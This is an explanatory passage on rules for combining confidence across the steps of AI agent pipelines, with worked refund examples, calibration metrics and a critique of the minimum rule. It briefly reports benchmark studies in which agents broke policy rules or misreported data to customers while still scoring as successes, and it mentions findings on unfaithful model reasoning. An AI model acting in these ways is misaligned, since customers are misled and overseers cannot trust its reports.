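# Combining confidence across the steps of an AI pipeline: weakest-link, product, Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer rules

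## What a confidence number refers to when a decision has several steps

An AI agent is a language model (a system trained to produce text) that works through a task in several steps, such as reading documents, calling software tools and acting on the results. Any step can go wrong, and many systems attach a probability to each step. Combining confidence means turning these probabilities into a single number that a person or another program can act on. Several rules do this, and they give different results from the same inputs, partly because they compute different quantities.

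A step confidence is the probability a system gives that one step or input is correct. For example, an agent deciding whether to approve a shop's refund might have a step confidence of 0.95 that it has read the receipt correctly, 0.90 that it has found the clause of the refund policy that applies, and 0.80 that the clause covers the item. All three must be right for the argument to hold. Two fraud checks also indicate that the customer is genuine, each with a step confidence of 0.70.

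In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on much the same work. They ran 15 models on τ-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation across all the models.

### Serial steps and parallel evidence

The receipt, the clause and the judgement are serial steps. If the agent has found the wrong clause, reading the receipt perfectly doesn't correct the argument. The two fraud checks are parallel evidence about whether the customer is genuine, so if one turns out to be worthless, the other still provides some evidence.

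Philosophers of argument draw a similar distinction between linked premises, which work together to support a conclusion, and convergent premises, which are separately relevant to it. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, traces this distinction to a 1977 textbook by Stephen Thomas. According to Hitchcock, separating convergent reasons is useful in practice because when one fails, you can still estimate what the others contribute. Hitchcock also warns that some arguments fit either description about equally well.

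Adding a serial requirement can never raise the probability that everything is right, but adding a second source that agrees with the first usually should raise the probability of the claim. Hitchcock recounts that the philosopher John Pollock doubted that independent arguments add up, and took a conclusion to be only as strong as its best single argument. Marcin Selinger, by contrast, proposed a formula that gives two independent arguments of strength 3/4 a combined strength of 7/8. This dispute matters less for the fraud checks than it seems, because Pollock accepted that two independent witnesses are more reliable than one. He explained this by treating their testimony as premises of a single argument, and two agreeing fraud checks can be treated the same way.

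One pipeline can contain both structures, with one nested inside the other. If the shop pays only genuine customers, "the customer is genuine" becomes another serial requirement, and confidence in it comes from the two fraud checks together. If a designer mistakenly treats those checks as serial steps, a second check that agrees with the first makes the refund look less safe.

### Four things "the confidence" may mean

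Suppose the shop's manager sees one percentage beside the agent's recommendation. This number could be the joint confidence, the probability that every required step is correct. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) define Y_t as 1 if step t succeeds and 0 if it fails. If no later step can repair an earlier failure, the trajectory (the full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations it receives) succeeds only when Y_1 × Y_2 × … × Y_T = 1. Joint confidence is the probability that this product equals 1.

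A confidence number for a single step depends on what counts as a correct step. A step may count as correct when it meets its own local goal, or when a successful finish is still possible after it. The first definition is easier to check, but it allows a step to count as correct even if it makes the next one fail. The second rules this out, but as Lin and colleagues point out, nobody can observe locally, during the run, whether a successful finish remains possible.

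The manager may care more about conclusion confidence, the probability that the final answer is correct. An agent can misread the policy and still approve a refund that the shop really does owe. If correct steps always lead to a correct answer, then

conclusion confidence = joint confidence + P(some step fails) × P(answer right, given that some step fails).

If joint confidence (the probability that every step is correct) is 0.60, and the pipeline still reaches the right answer in a quarter of the cases where a step fails, then conclusion confidence (the probability that the final answer is right) is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.25 = 0.70. In a yes-or-no decision, chance alone can make conclusion confidence considerably higher than joint confidence. Agents that retry failed tool calls or review their plans widen this gap further.

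In tests, agents often reach the right outcome despite faulty steps. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) re-examined runs by three models that τ-bench had scored as successes. Between 27% and 78% of them, depending on the model and the kind of task, contained a violation such as breaking a policy rule or misreporting data to the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on τ², a related benchmark. Neither figure directly measures the gap between joint and conclusion confidence, and both probably overstate it, because many of the violations could not have made the answer wrong. In *Willful Disobedience*, 449 of 723 recorded instances consisted of sending the user a message and calling a tool in the same turn. Still, an auditor checking whether the agent followed procedure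 needs a different number from a manager checking whether the money was owed.

A third possible meaning is the strength of the support behind a claim. The agent might put 0.80 on "the clause covers this item" because the shop has settled hundreds of similar cases and four in five went that way. It might also put 0.80 on it after a glance at one vague sentence, but that figure could change a lot once somebody reads the policy's appendix. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), which governs analysis in the US intelligence agencies, distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgement. It gives likelihood a scale ("likely" means 55–80%) and forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The UN climate panel's *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* (IPCC, 2017) likewise reserves "confidence" for a qualitative grade, based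 on the evidence and how far it agrees, and expresses quantified uncertainty as probability.

A single probability also doesn't show why the agent is uncertain, which determines what it should do next. If the request is ambiguous, the agent should ask the customer. If it lacks a fact, it should look the fact up. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that pipelines usually drop even the probability, because one component passes on only a result, such as a clause reference, and the next treats it as settled. Passing an uncertainty signal along with the result reduced downstream overconfidence in every model they evaluated.

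Finally, the figure may be only a ranking score. Then 0.80 means only "more likely to be right than the cases marked 0.70", and halving every score would leave the order unchanged. A ranking is enough for a manager who has time to review the ten most doubtful refunds each day, but not for a rule that pays automatically above 0.90 on the assumption that nine in ten of those payments will be right. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about uncertainty signals in general: triage mainly needs a useful ordering, automatic control needs thresholds that stay stable, and a signal that is adequate for one use can be inadequate for another.

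### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the frequency of being right. If the agent marks 100 refund decisions 0.80 and 80 of them are correct, it is calibrated at that level. Discrimination is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones. A score can be perfect on one of these measures and fail on the other.

For example, an agent might make 100 refund decisions and get 75 right. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 0.90, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a confidence of 0.60, and 35 of those are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups decisions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Here the ECE is 0.5 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10.

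The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A right decision at 0.90 confidence scores 0.01, and a wrong one scores 0.81. The average over all 100 decisions is 0.195.

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, as how often a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. A coin flip gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The 100 refunds contain 75 × 25 = 1,875 pairs of one right and one wrong decision. The right decision has the higher confidence in 600 of them and ties in 925. With each tie counted as half, AUROC is about 0.57.

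The table compares the agent's scores with three other ways of scoring the same 100 decisions.

| Confidence given to the 100 decisions | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 on 50 (40 right), 0.60 on 50 (35 right) | 0.10 | 0.1950 | 0.57 |
| 0.75 on every decision | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.50 |
| 0.80 on the first 50, 0.70 on the other 50 | 0 | 0.1850 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 on all 75 right ones, 0.50 on all 25 wrong ones | 0.425 | 0.1825 | 1.00 |

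The constant forecast of 0.75 has no calibration error, but it is useless for deciding which refunds to check. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) prove in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that any forecaster that always gives the system's overall accuracy has zero calibration error and chance-level discrimination. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports AUROC and the Brier score alongside ECE. The confidence numbers in the last row are poorly calibrated, but any cut-off between 0.50 and 0.60 catches all 25 wrong decisions.

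The constant also has a better Brier score than the agent's original scores. A decomposition that Lin and colleagues credit to Murphy explains why. The Brier score equals a base-rate term (0.1875 here, the same in every row), plus a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones. For the agent's scores, the penalty is 0.01 and the reward is 0.0025. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found something similar when it put 200 questions to 15 real models. Several had a worse Brier score than a calibrated-random baseline, despite reasonable accuracy, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

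A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the evaluator groups the decisions. If all the agent's decisions go into one group running from 0.5 to 1, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.75, so the measured error falls from 0.10 to zero. Calibration also depends on the mix of cases. If the agent handles equal numbers of clothing and electronics refunds, and is right on 90% of the clothing refunds and 60% of the electronics refunds, a constant confidence of 0.75 is calibrated for the shop as a whole but 15 points too high for electronics.

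Calibration and discrimination do not always improve together. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but discrimination on GAIA, a benchmark of web browsing and file handling, had not, and had got worse in some of the newest models. Developers seldom publish the figures a buyer would need to check these properties. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases and found that none included calibration.

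### Where step confidences come from

The easiest way to get a confidence number for a step is to prompt the model for one after it completes the step. This works with any model, including those that outsiders can access only through text. The numbers tend to be high and round, and they change with the wording of the prompt.

A language model writes in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text. Long answers then score low merely for being long, so evaluators often take the T-th root of the product for a text of T tokens. The probability is also split among different wordings of the same answer, so "30 days" and "within a month" each get only part of it, even if the policy treats them as the same. Another method shows the model its own answer and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True".

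Agreement among samples avoids this problem. The system runs the step many times and groups the results by meaning. If 12 of 16 runs pick the same clause, the confidence is 0.75, but getting that number takes 16 runs. Actions are also harder to group than answers. Lin and colleagues give the example of two different database queries that return the same result. Identical tool calls can also return different results once the environment has changed.

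Trained scorers are separate models that learn from labelled examples to predict whether a step is correct. Some, called probes, read the language model's internal activations. Others, called process reward models, score each step of another model's reasoning. Both need suitable training data, and it is unclear how well they work on new kinds of tasks. Lin and colleagues found no study of whether probes trained on factual questions can judge actions in long tool-using runs.

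The choice of method can matter a great deal. Matta and colleagues compared three of them on factual questions with one open model, Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking. Agreement among 16 samples reached an AUROC of 0.825, while stated numbers and the "True" probability both scored below 0.60 because almost all their values were at the extremes. But on two-part questions, the sampling method gave the whole question a higher confidence than the second part with the first part's answer supplied 31% of the time, which no consistent set of probabilities allows. Some of these violations may be noise, since 16 samples give a coarse estimate.

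Real pipelines often mix methods of measuring confidence. In the refund case, the 0.95 might come from a text-recognition tool, the 0.90 from a search score and the 0.80 from the agent's own statement of confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that such signals are not interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated token probabilities and badly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. Any rule that combines the three numbers without adjusting them treats them as if they were on the same scale.

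### The four rules

The weakest-link rule, also known as min-capping, sets the overall confidence at or below the lowest step confidence. The product rule multiplies the step confidences, which gives the joint confidence if the steps fail independently. Bayes' rule starts from a prior probability for a claim and updates it with each piece of evidence according to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dempster–Shafer theory represents each source by a mass function, which divides belief among sets of possibilities, including a set that means "don't know", and then combines the mass functions into one.

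## Capping confidence at the weakest input

The weakest-link rule has two forms. The equality form sets the pipeline's confidence to the lowest step confidence, C = min(c₁, …, cₙ). The ceiling form requires only that the pipeline's confidence be no higher than that, C ≤ min(c₁, …, cₙ). In the refund case, where the step confidences are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the equality form gives 0.80, while the ceiling form allows any value up to 0.80, including the product, 0.684, and even 0.10. Spaans (2021), in *Intrinsic Argument Strength in Structured Argumentation*, treats the two forms as separate principles and remarks that most ways of scoring an argument will fail the equality form.

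Accepting the weakest input's confidence as a ceiling therefore doesn't by itself justify reporting it as the overall confidence. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does use the minimum across an agent's steps as one of three candidate confidences for a whole trajectory, alongside the average and the confidence at the last step.

### From syllogisms to degrees of necessity

Under an old maxim of logic, the conclusion follows the weaker premise. If one premise of a syllogism is negative, so is the conclusion, and if one premise is about "some" rather than "all", the conclusion is about "some" too. Aristotle's pupil Theophrastus extended the maxim to necessity, so that if one premise is necessary and the other merely happens to be true, the conclusion merely happens to be true. These categories only rank premises as stronger or weaker, so they can't be multiplied.

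In the 1970s the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen worked out a graded version, which he called non-Pascalian because it departs from the ordinary probability calculus that goes back to Pascal. It grades a claim by how many relevant ways of being wrong investigators have tested and ruled out, and it gives "A and B" the lower of the two grades. Cohen had courts in mind. If a plaintiff must prove two independent points and proves each to a probability of 0.7, the joint probability is only 0.49. On a strict reading of "more likely than not", that plaintiff should lose, which Cohen thought absurd.

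Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, applies the minimum to arguments that new information can overturn. If no other argument bears on the matter, an argument justifies its conclusion as strongly as the weakest of its premises and the reasons that connect them. For each ticket in a fair million-ticket lottery, there is a very strong reason to believe that it will lose. The minimum of a million such strengths is just as strong, so a pipeline that took only this rule from Pollock would support "every ticket will lose", although one ticket must win. Pollock avoids this with a theory of defeat, in which the description of the lottery and the claims about all the other tickets together give a counter-argument against each claim, so that all the claims are defeated.

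In possibilistic logic, which Didier Dubois and Henri Prade developed from the 1980s on, the minimum is exactly right. Each situation gets a degree of possibility, from 0 (excluded) to 1 (no surprise at all), and a set of situations is as possible as its most possible member. Hence Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B)), where Π stands for possibility. The necessity of a claim is N(A) = 1 − Π(not A). It follows that

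N(A and B) = 1 − max(Π(not A), Π(not B)) = min(N(A), N(B)).

Suppose a misread receipt has possibility 0.05, a wrong clause 0.10, and a clause that doesn't cover the item 0.20. The possibility that at least one of these errors has occurred is 0.20, the largest of these, so the necessity that none has occurred is 0.80. If the same figures were probabilities, the chance of at least one error could be as high as 0.35, because the probabilities add up when no two errors occur together. The minimum rule counts only the most plausible error, which is reasonable for someone who can rank errors by plausibility but has no idea how often they occur. The 0.80 therefore doesn't mean that the pipeline will be right four times in five.

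### Changes that leave the minimum where it was

Spaans sets out 13 principles that a method for scoring an argument from the weights of its premises and inferences could satisfy. Multiplying the weights satisfies 12 of them, and taking the minimum satisfies 9. Under both methods, the score never exceeds the lowest weight, a single zero weight makes the score zero, and a premise that is certain doesn't lower the score. The methods differ on five of the principles.

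| Principle | What it requires | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antecedent Weakening | One more uncertain requirement lowers the score | Yes | No |
| Inferential Weakening | An uncertain inference makes the conclusion weaker than anything it rests on | Yes | No |
| Inference Weight Sensitivity | A weaker inference from the same premises gives a lower score | Yes | No |
| Proportionality | Weaker support throughout gives a lower score | Yes | No |
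| Weakest Link | The score equals the lowest weight | No | Yes |

In the refund case, the minimum would stay at 0.80 even if the agent's confidence in its reading of the receipt fell from 0.95 to 0.81. It would also stay at 0.80 if the shop added a fourth requirement and the agent was 0.80 confident that it was met.

The count of 12 to 9 doesn't settle which method is better. Spaans chose the principles because most seem intuitively desirable, and Cohen or Pollock would reject the first four. Probability theory doesn't fully endorse those four either, since adding a requirement that always holds when the others hold doesn't lower the joint probability. Spaans's version of the product counts every use of a premise, so an argument that relies on the receipt's date twice multiplies 0.95 by itself, even though both uses are right or wrong together. The minimum stays at 0.95 however often the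 argument uses the date. A product that counted each premise only once would also avoid this double counting.

Spaans also shows that a large class of methods never exceeds the ceiling. One multiplies the strength of the weakest premise by that of the inference. If the receipt and the clause are the premises and the agent's judgement is the inference, this method gives 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72.

### The 2026 case for AI reasoning

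Sankalp Gilda and Shlok Gilda have made the fullest recent case for the rule in AI systems, over several papers. Their starting point, set out by Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, is that coding assistants propose design decisions faster than teams can check them, and that people tend to average several weak reasons into one that looks strong. In April, Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Structured Abductive-Deductive-Inductive Reasoning for LLMs via Algebraic Invariants*, extended the proposal to chains of reasoning by language models. They require any rule Γ for combining scores to satisfy five invariants:

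- A single premise keeps its score: Γ([x]) = x.
- The order of the premises makes no difference.
- Changing a premise affects only the conclusions that depend on it.
- The result never exceeds the lowest score: Γ(S) ≤ min(S).
- Raising the score of a premise never lowers the result.

The framework then caps confidence by type of evidence, at 0.70 for an informal observation, 0.85 for a structured argument, 0.95 for a measurement and 0.99 for a formal proof. A second cap depends on how far the claim has been checked. It is 0.35 for an untested hypothesis, 0.75 for one that fits what the team already knows, and 1.00 after an empirical test. Evidence from a different context loses 0.40, and evidence past its expiry date drops to 0.1.

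Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the ceilings are configurable defaults that nobody has calibrated against outcomes, but by July they were defending the figures as "not arbitrary". In *Position*, Gilda and Gilda (2026) link the 0.70 to an Anthropic finding that models' written reasoning was faithful in only 25–39% of cases. In April they had used the same finding to argue for a limit of 0.39. The finding supports neither number, because Anthropic measured how often models admitted to using a hint, not how likely a claim is to be true.

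Fixed ceilings can also give different cases the same score. If the agent's judgement about the clause counts as an untested hypothesis, a refund the agent is 60% sure about and one it is 99% sure about both score 0.35. The manager can no longer use the score to decide which to check first.

Their standard example is a chain with scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.30. *Your reasoning chain has a ceiling* (2026), a conference poster by Gilda and Gilda, assigns these scores to three statements: all metals conduct electricity, iron is a metal, therefore all iron tools are safe to touch. The minimum of 0.30 reveals the bad last step, which the average of 0.72 hides. The table also gives the product for this example, for two others from the January and April papers, and for the refund.

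| Scores | Average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron tools: 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Advice on parallel computing in Python: 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Choice of a caching database: 0.95, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Refund: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The examples are a good argument against averaging serial steps, but the product can also be used to find the weak step. In the database example, Gilda and Gilda also prefer the minimum because it shows the team what to fix. The premise at 0.70 is a traffic forecast extrapolated from a blog post, and a proper load test would raise the minimum to 0.90. But the same premise has the largest effect on the product. Adding 0.05 to the forecast raises the product by 0.043, compared with 0.033 for the vendor's documentation and 0.032 for the benchmark. In any case, a system can display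 its weakest step next to whatever combined figure it reports.

### The uniqueness argument

The poster makes a stronger claim, that the minimum is the only acceptable rule. If the five invariants are the test, the product is a counterexample because it satisfies all of them. A single premise keeps its score, order makes no difference, unrelated premises have no effect, a × b never exceeds the smaller of a and b, and raising a premise's score never lowers the result. Gilda and Gilda acknowledge that the product never exceeds the lowest score when scores are at most 1, as theirs always are. Because the invariants set no lower limit on the result, they even allow a useless rule that returns 0 whenever there are two or more premises.

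The theorem behind the claim is sound, but it starts from a different premise. It concerns t-norms, which are functions T(x, y) on numbers from 0 to 1 that are commutative, associative and non-decreasing, and for which T(x, 1) = x. If a t-norm also satisfies T(x, x) = x for every x, it must be the minimum. The proof that Gilda and Gilda give is short. For x ≤ y,

x = T(x, x) ≤ T(x, y) ≤ T(x, 1) = x,

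so T(x, y) = x, the smaller of the two.

The condition T(x, x) = x is much stronger than the first invariant, which covers only a single premise. The April paper distinguishes the two, but then states that the minimum is the only continuous t-norm that satisfies the first invariant and the ceiling. This is wrong, because the product is also a continuous t-norm and satisfies both.

The stronger premise, T(x, x) = x, is right when both inputs come from the same evidence. Gilda and Gilda argued for it in January on the grounds that applying the same evidence twice should change nothing. But T receives only two numbers, with no information about where they came from. Consider three pairs of claims about fair coins, in which every claim has probability 0.5. "This coin lands heads" and the same claim repeated are both true with probability 0.5. "This coin lands heads" and "that other coin lands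 heads" are both true with probability 0.25. "This coin lands heads" and "this coin lands tails" are never both true. T(0.5, 0.5) can have only one value, so it can't be right for all three pairs, and the premise sets that value to 0.5, which is right only for the repeated claim.

One of the April paper's examples is like the third pair. A knowledge base holds one premise at 0.9 and a contradictory one at 0.3. The two premises cannot both be true, so their joint confidence is zero. Gilda and Gilda nevertheless approve of capping anything that depends on both at 0.3, because they take the low figure as a sign of a conflict.

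### What REVEAL measured

Gilda and Gilda also claim experimental support, citing *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024). In April they cited it as showing that the weakest step limits the reliability of a model's reasoning, and in July as showing that the least confident step predicts failure better than any average. The paper instead presents REVEAL, a dataset for testing programs that check reasoning. REVEAL contains 1,002 written-out answers by three language models to 704 questions, divided into 3,360 steps. Human annotators labelled whether each step was relevant, whether Wikipedia passages supported its facts, and whether it followed from earlier steps.

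REVEAL defines a chain as correct if every relevant step is correct. This definition uses the weakest-link idea, but the experiments don't test it. The steps have labels but no confidence scores. If correct is 1 and incorrect is 0, the minimum and the product of the labels are always equal.

The experiments compared using a language model to judge the whole chain at once with using it to judge each step and reject the chain if any step failed. Checking step by step was better for all four models. On macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives correct and incorrect chains equal weight, GPT-3 rose from 35.6 to 71.9 and PaLM-2-L from 61.9 to 76.4. This is a good reason to check steps separately, but it doesn't show how to combine their probabilities.

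REVEAL also gives some reason to doubt the ceiling. Jacovi and colleagues stress that an answer can be correct even when the reasoning isn't, and their opening example is such a case. The labels can also make a chain look weaker than it is. Of the 40 steps they examined that the retrieved passages didn't support, 21 were factually correct.

### Does the ceiling hold?

Suppose a yes-or-no conclusion rests on one doubtful premise, held with confidence 0.80, and everything else is certain. The answer is right whenever the premise is true and half the time when it is false, so confidence in the conclusion is 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.90. A system that caps confidence at the weakest input must report 0.80 or less, even though it would be right in about 900 of a thousand such cases.

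With several steps, confidence in the conclusion may stay at or below that of the weakest input, but this isn't guaranteed. If the three refund steps fail independently, the joint confidence that all three are correct is 0.684. Confidence in the conclusion then stays at or below 0.80 only if the agent reaches the right answer in no more than about 37% of the cases where some step fails. If it reaches the right answer in half of those cases, confidence in the conclusion is 0.84.

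Retries can raise the success rate above the cap even more easily. If each search succeeds 60% of the time and the agent can make three independent attempts, it finds the document in 93.6% of runs. A cap based on a single attempt's confidence would still be 0.60.

Valid inference sets a lower limit on the conclusion's probability, although Gilda and Gilda present the ceiling as a structural property of such inference. If the premises entail the conclusion, the conclusion is true whenever they all are, so its probability is at least their joint probability. It can be higher, because the conclusion may be true for other reasons. In possibilistic logic, which they cite in support, a weight is likewise a guaranteed minimum degree of necessity. A chain whose weakest formula has weight 0.80 therefore shows that the conclusion is necessary to degree at least 0.80. If a second chain reaches the same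 conclusion at 0.85, the conclusion gets 0.85.

The best defense of the ceiling is that it limits the support this argument gives the answer. If the premise fails, the argument gives no reason to believe the answer, even if the answer happens to be right. On this view, the extra 0.10 in the example comes from chance. This position is coherent and close to what Cohen and Pollock meant by their grades. An auditor could use such a figure to judge whether the agent's stated reasons justify the refund.

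This reply means, though, that the number is no longer the probability that the answer is right. If it were, a confidence of 0.30 in "approve" would mean 0.70 for "refuse", and the system should refuse. As a measure of support, 0.30 for approving is compatible with 0.30 for refusing, or with none. A shop that pays refunds automatically above 0.90 can't use the number without first checking how often refunds at each level of support turn out to be right. The manager also needs to know which kind of figure is on the screen, and Gilda and Gilda's word for it, "reliability", suggests a probability.

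### Cautious next to an average, optimistic about the steps

A defender of the rule could also take confidence to mean joint confidence, the probability that every step is right. Then the ceiling must hold, because the steps can't all be right more often than the least reliable one is. But setting the pipeline's confidence equal to the lowest step confidence then gives the highest value that the step confidences allow.

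Suppose that in 100 refunds the agent misjudges the clause's coverage 20 times, finds the wrong clause 10 times and misreads the receipt 5 times. If the errors never coincide, all three steps are right in 65 cases. If the errors are independent, the figure is about 68. It reaches 80, the figure the minimum gives, only if every wrong clause and every misread receipt falls among the 20 misjudged cases. Using the minimum therefore means assuming that errors overlap as much as possible. This may be roughly true when one hard document causes all the errors, but a designer who picks the minimum for safety probably doesn't mean to assume it.

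The gap between the minimum and the product grows with the number of steps. Ten steps at 0.95 have a minimum of 0.95 but, if they are independent, a joint confidence of 0.60. Confidence should fall as serial steps are added, because each step is another requirement that must be met. Gilda and Gilda's objection that the product penalises more evidence therefore doesn't apply to serial steps.

In July, Gilda and Gilda dropped their claim that the minimum is unique, and they now call it the conservative end of a family, the ordered weighted averages. To compute one, sort the scores from highest to lowest and take an average weighted by position. Putting all the weight on the last position gives the minimum, equal weights give the ordinary average, and all the weight on the first gives the maximum. A pessimism parameter ρ runs from 0 at the maximum to 1 at the minimum. For the refund, putting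 half the weight on the middle score and half on the lowest gives ρ = 0.75 and a result of 0.85. Gilda and Gilda want evaluators to state which setting they use, which seems right to me as a reporting rule. Evaluators would also have to state the weights, since ρ = 0.5 fits both the average of the three refund scores, 0.88, and the middle score alone, 0.90.

Every member of this family gives a result between the lowest and the highest score. The refund's 0.684 is below the lowest score, so even the minimum, the family's most pessimistic member, is too high for independent serial steps. Among t-norms, the minimum gives the highest result, because T(x, y) can't exceed T(x, 1) = x or T(1, y) = y.

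Gilda and Gilda re-ranked models on HELM, a public set of leaderboards from Stanford, by minimum score instead of average to show that the choice matters. On HELM Capabilities, with 22 models and five benchmarks, four models stayed in the top five, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 5th to 12th because it scored 0.28 on a hard mathematics test. On HELM Lite, with 54 models and ten tasks, no model stayed in the top five, and one model moved 21 places.

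These rankings show how much the rule can change a result, but not which ranking is better, because there is no outcome to compare them with. The HELM Lite result can also be explained by differences in how tasks are scored. The lowest scores came from a translation task measured by BLEU, which counts overlapping word sequences between a translation and a reference text. A good translation can score low on BLEU, and Gilda and Gilda put typical scores for the task at about 0.26, while leading models score above 0.90 on school mathematics. The minimum therefore ranks models largely by their translation scores. In a pipeline, the cap can likewise follow one tool because its scores run lower than the others', even if it is not the least reliable step.

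### Corroborating sources

The minimum of the refund agent's two fraud checks is 0.70, and it would still be 0.70 with ten such checks. Adding a third check that also favours the customer, but only at 0.60, lowers the minimum to 0.60, so evidence that supports the claim reduces the combined confidence in it.

Gilda and Gilda accept the objection that three independent studies at 0.8 should count for more than one. They describe the minimum as a deliberate trade-off and justify it only for serial chains, but their implementation applies it everywhere as a safe default. They worry that a language model could write ten vague observations and combine them into apparent certainty, which the minimum does prevent.

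The older theories are less severe. Pollock's theory and possibilistic logic both take the minimum confidence along each chain of reasoning and the maximum across separate chains. Extra support therefore can't lower the result, though it may not raise it. Under either theory, the third fraud check would leave the result at 0.70.

The replacements Gilda and Gilda suggest for parallel evidence move confidence in opposite directions. In January they proposed the product for independent sources, which would turn two checks at 0.70 into 0.49, below the minimum. Their April paper has a more promising two-level design. It combines evidence within each role, using the minimum for tests that must all pass and the formula a + b − ab for quality reviews, then takes the minimum across roles. Gilda and Gilda say this preserves the ceiling because every operator within a role is a t-norm. The formula for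 reviews isn't a t-norm, since its result is never below its higher input, so the ceiling no longer holds for individual sources.

For corroborating evidence, combining the confidences before taking the minimum is better than taking a flat minimum. When the two fraud checks are treated as reviews, they combine to 0.91, and the minimum across the whole refund case is 0.80, the confidence in the judgement about the clause. A flat minimum over all five inputs would have been 0.70, and the manager would have looked at the fraud checks instead. But if both checks use the same customer database, 0.91 counts one piece of evidence twice, and 0.70 is the better figure for them.

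## Multiplying the confidence of the steps

When every step has to be right, the joint confidence can't be higher than the lowest step confidence, and it may be lower. Probability theory gives the exact value, but the calculation needs inputs that ordinary step confidences don't always provide.

### The chain rule

For the refund agent, the probability that all three steps are right is

P(receipt right) × P(clause right, given receipt right) × P(judgement right, given receipt and clause right).

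This is the chain rule. It works for any number of steps and any dependence between them, as long as each factor is the probability that a step succeeds given that all earlier steps succeeded. Lin and colleagues write q_t for the factor at step t. The hazard, 1 − q_t, is the probability that a run with no errors so far goes wrong at that step.

The product rule instead multiplies the ordinary step confidences, c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ. The result is correct if each step's confidence equals p_t, its success rate across all runs, and p_t equals q_t, its success rate when all earlier steps have succeeded. Independent steps meet the second condition.

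Some step confidences are already conditional. If the agent is instructed to assume that the receipt and the clause are correct and judge whether the item is covered, its 0.80 estimates the factor that the chain rule needs. The product is then correct even if the steps depend heavily on each other. If a separate checker bases the 0.80 on all past refunds, including those where the agent had the wrong clause, the figure is an overall success rate rather than a conditional one. The agent's 0.80 may also partly reflect uncertainty about the clause, in which case multiplying by the clause's 0.90 counts that uncertainty twice.

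A developer can estimate the exact factors from past runs, but fewer error-free runs remain to estimate each later factor. With 1,000 runs of twenty steps and a hazard of 0.05 at each step, only about 377 runs reach the last step without an error. Lin and colleagues suggest that a developer with enough labelled runs may do better to predict the success of the whole run directly.

### The Fréchet bounds

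If nobody knows how the steps depend on each other, their separate probabilities determine only a range for the joint probability. The ends of this range are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

For the refund, they give the same range as the earlier count of errors in 100 cases, from 0.65 (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 − 2) to 0.80. The product, 0.684, is near the bottom. Sometimes the range is enough for the manager to decide. If the shop pays automatically only when joint confidence exceeds 0.90, it won't pay this refund automatically, however the errors are related. If the threshold is 0.60, it will. How the errors are related matters only for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.80.

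| Steps | Lower bound | Product | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two at 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Refund: 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Twenty at 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| Twenty at 0.95 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.95 |

With twenty steps at 0.95, the pipeline's success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.95. In 100 runs, each step fails five times, for a total of 100 failures. If each failure falls in a different run, every run fails. If all twenty steps fail in the same five runs, the other 95 succeed. The developer of an agent like this needs to know whether failures tend to occur together, and measuring each step's success rate more precisely would help very little.

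### Correlation between steps

For two steps, one more number is enough. This is the correlation ρ between their outcomes, which is 0 if the steps are independent and positive if they tend to succeed or fail together. Then

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed with probability 0.90 and their successes have a correlation of 0.5, both succeed with probability 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.855. The chain rule gives the same result, since the second step succeeds in 95% of the runs where the first one did, and 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855.

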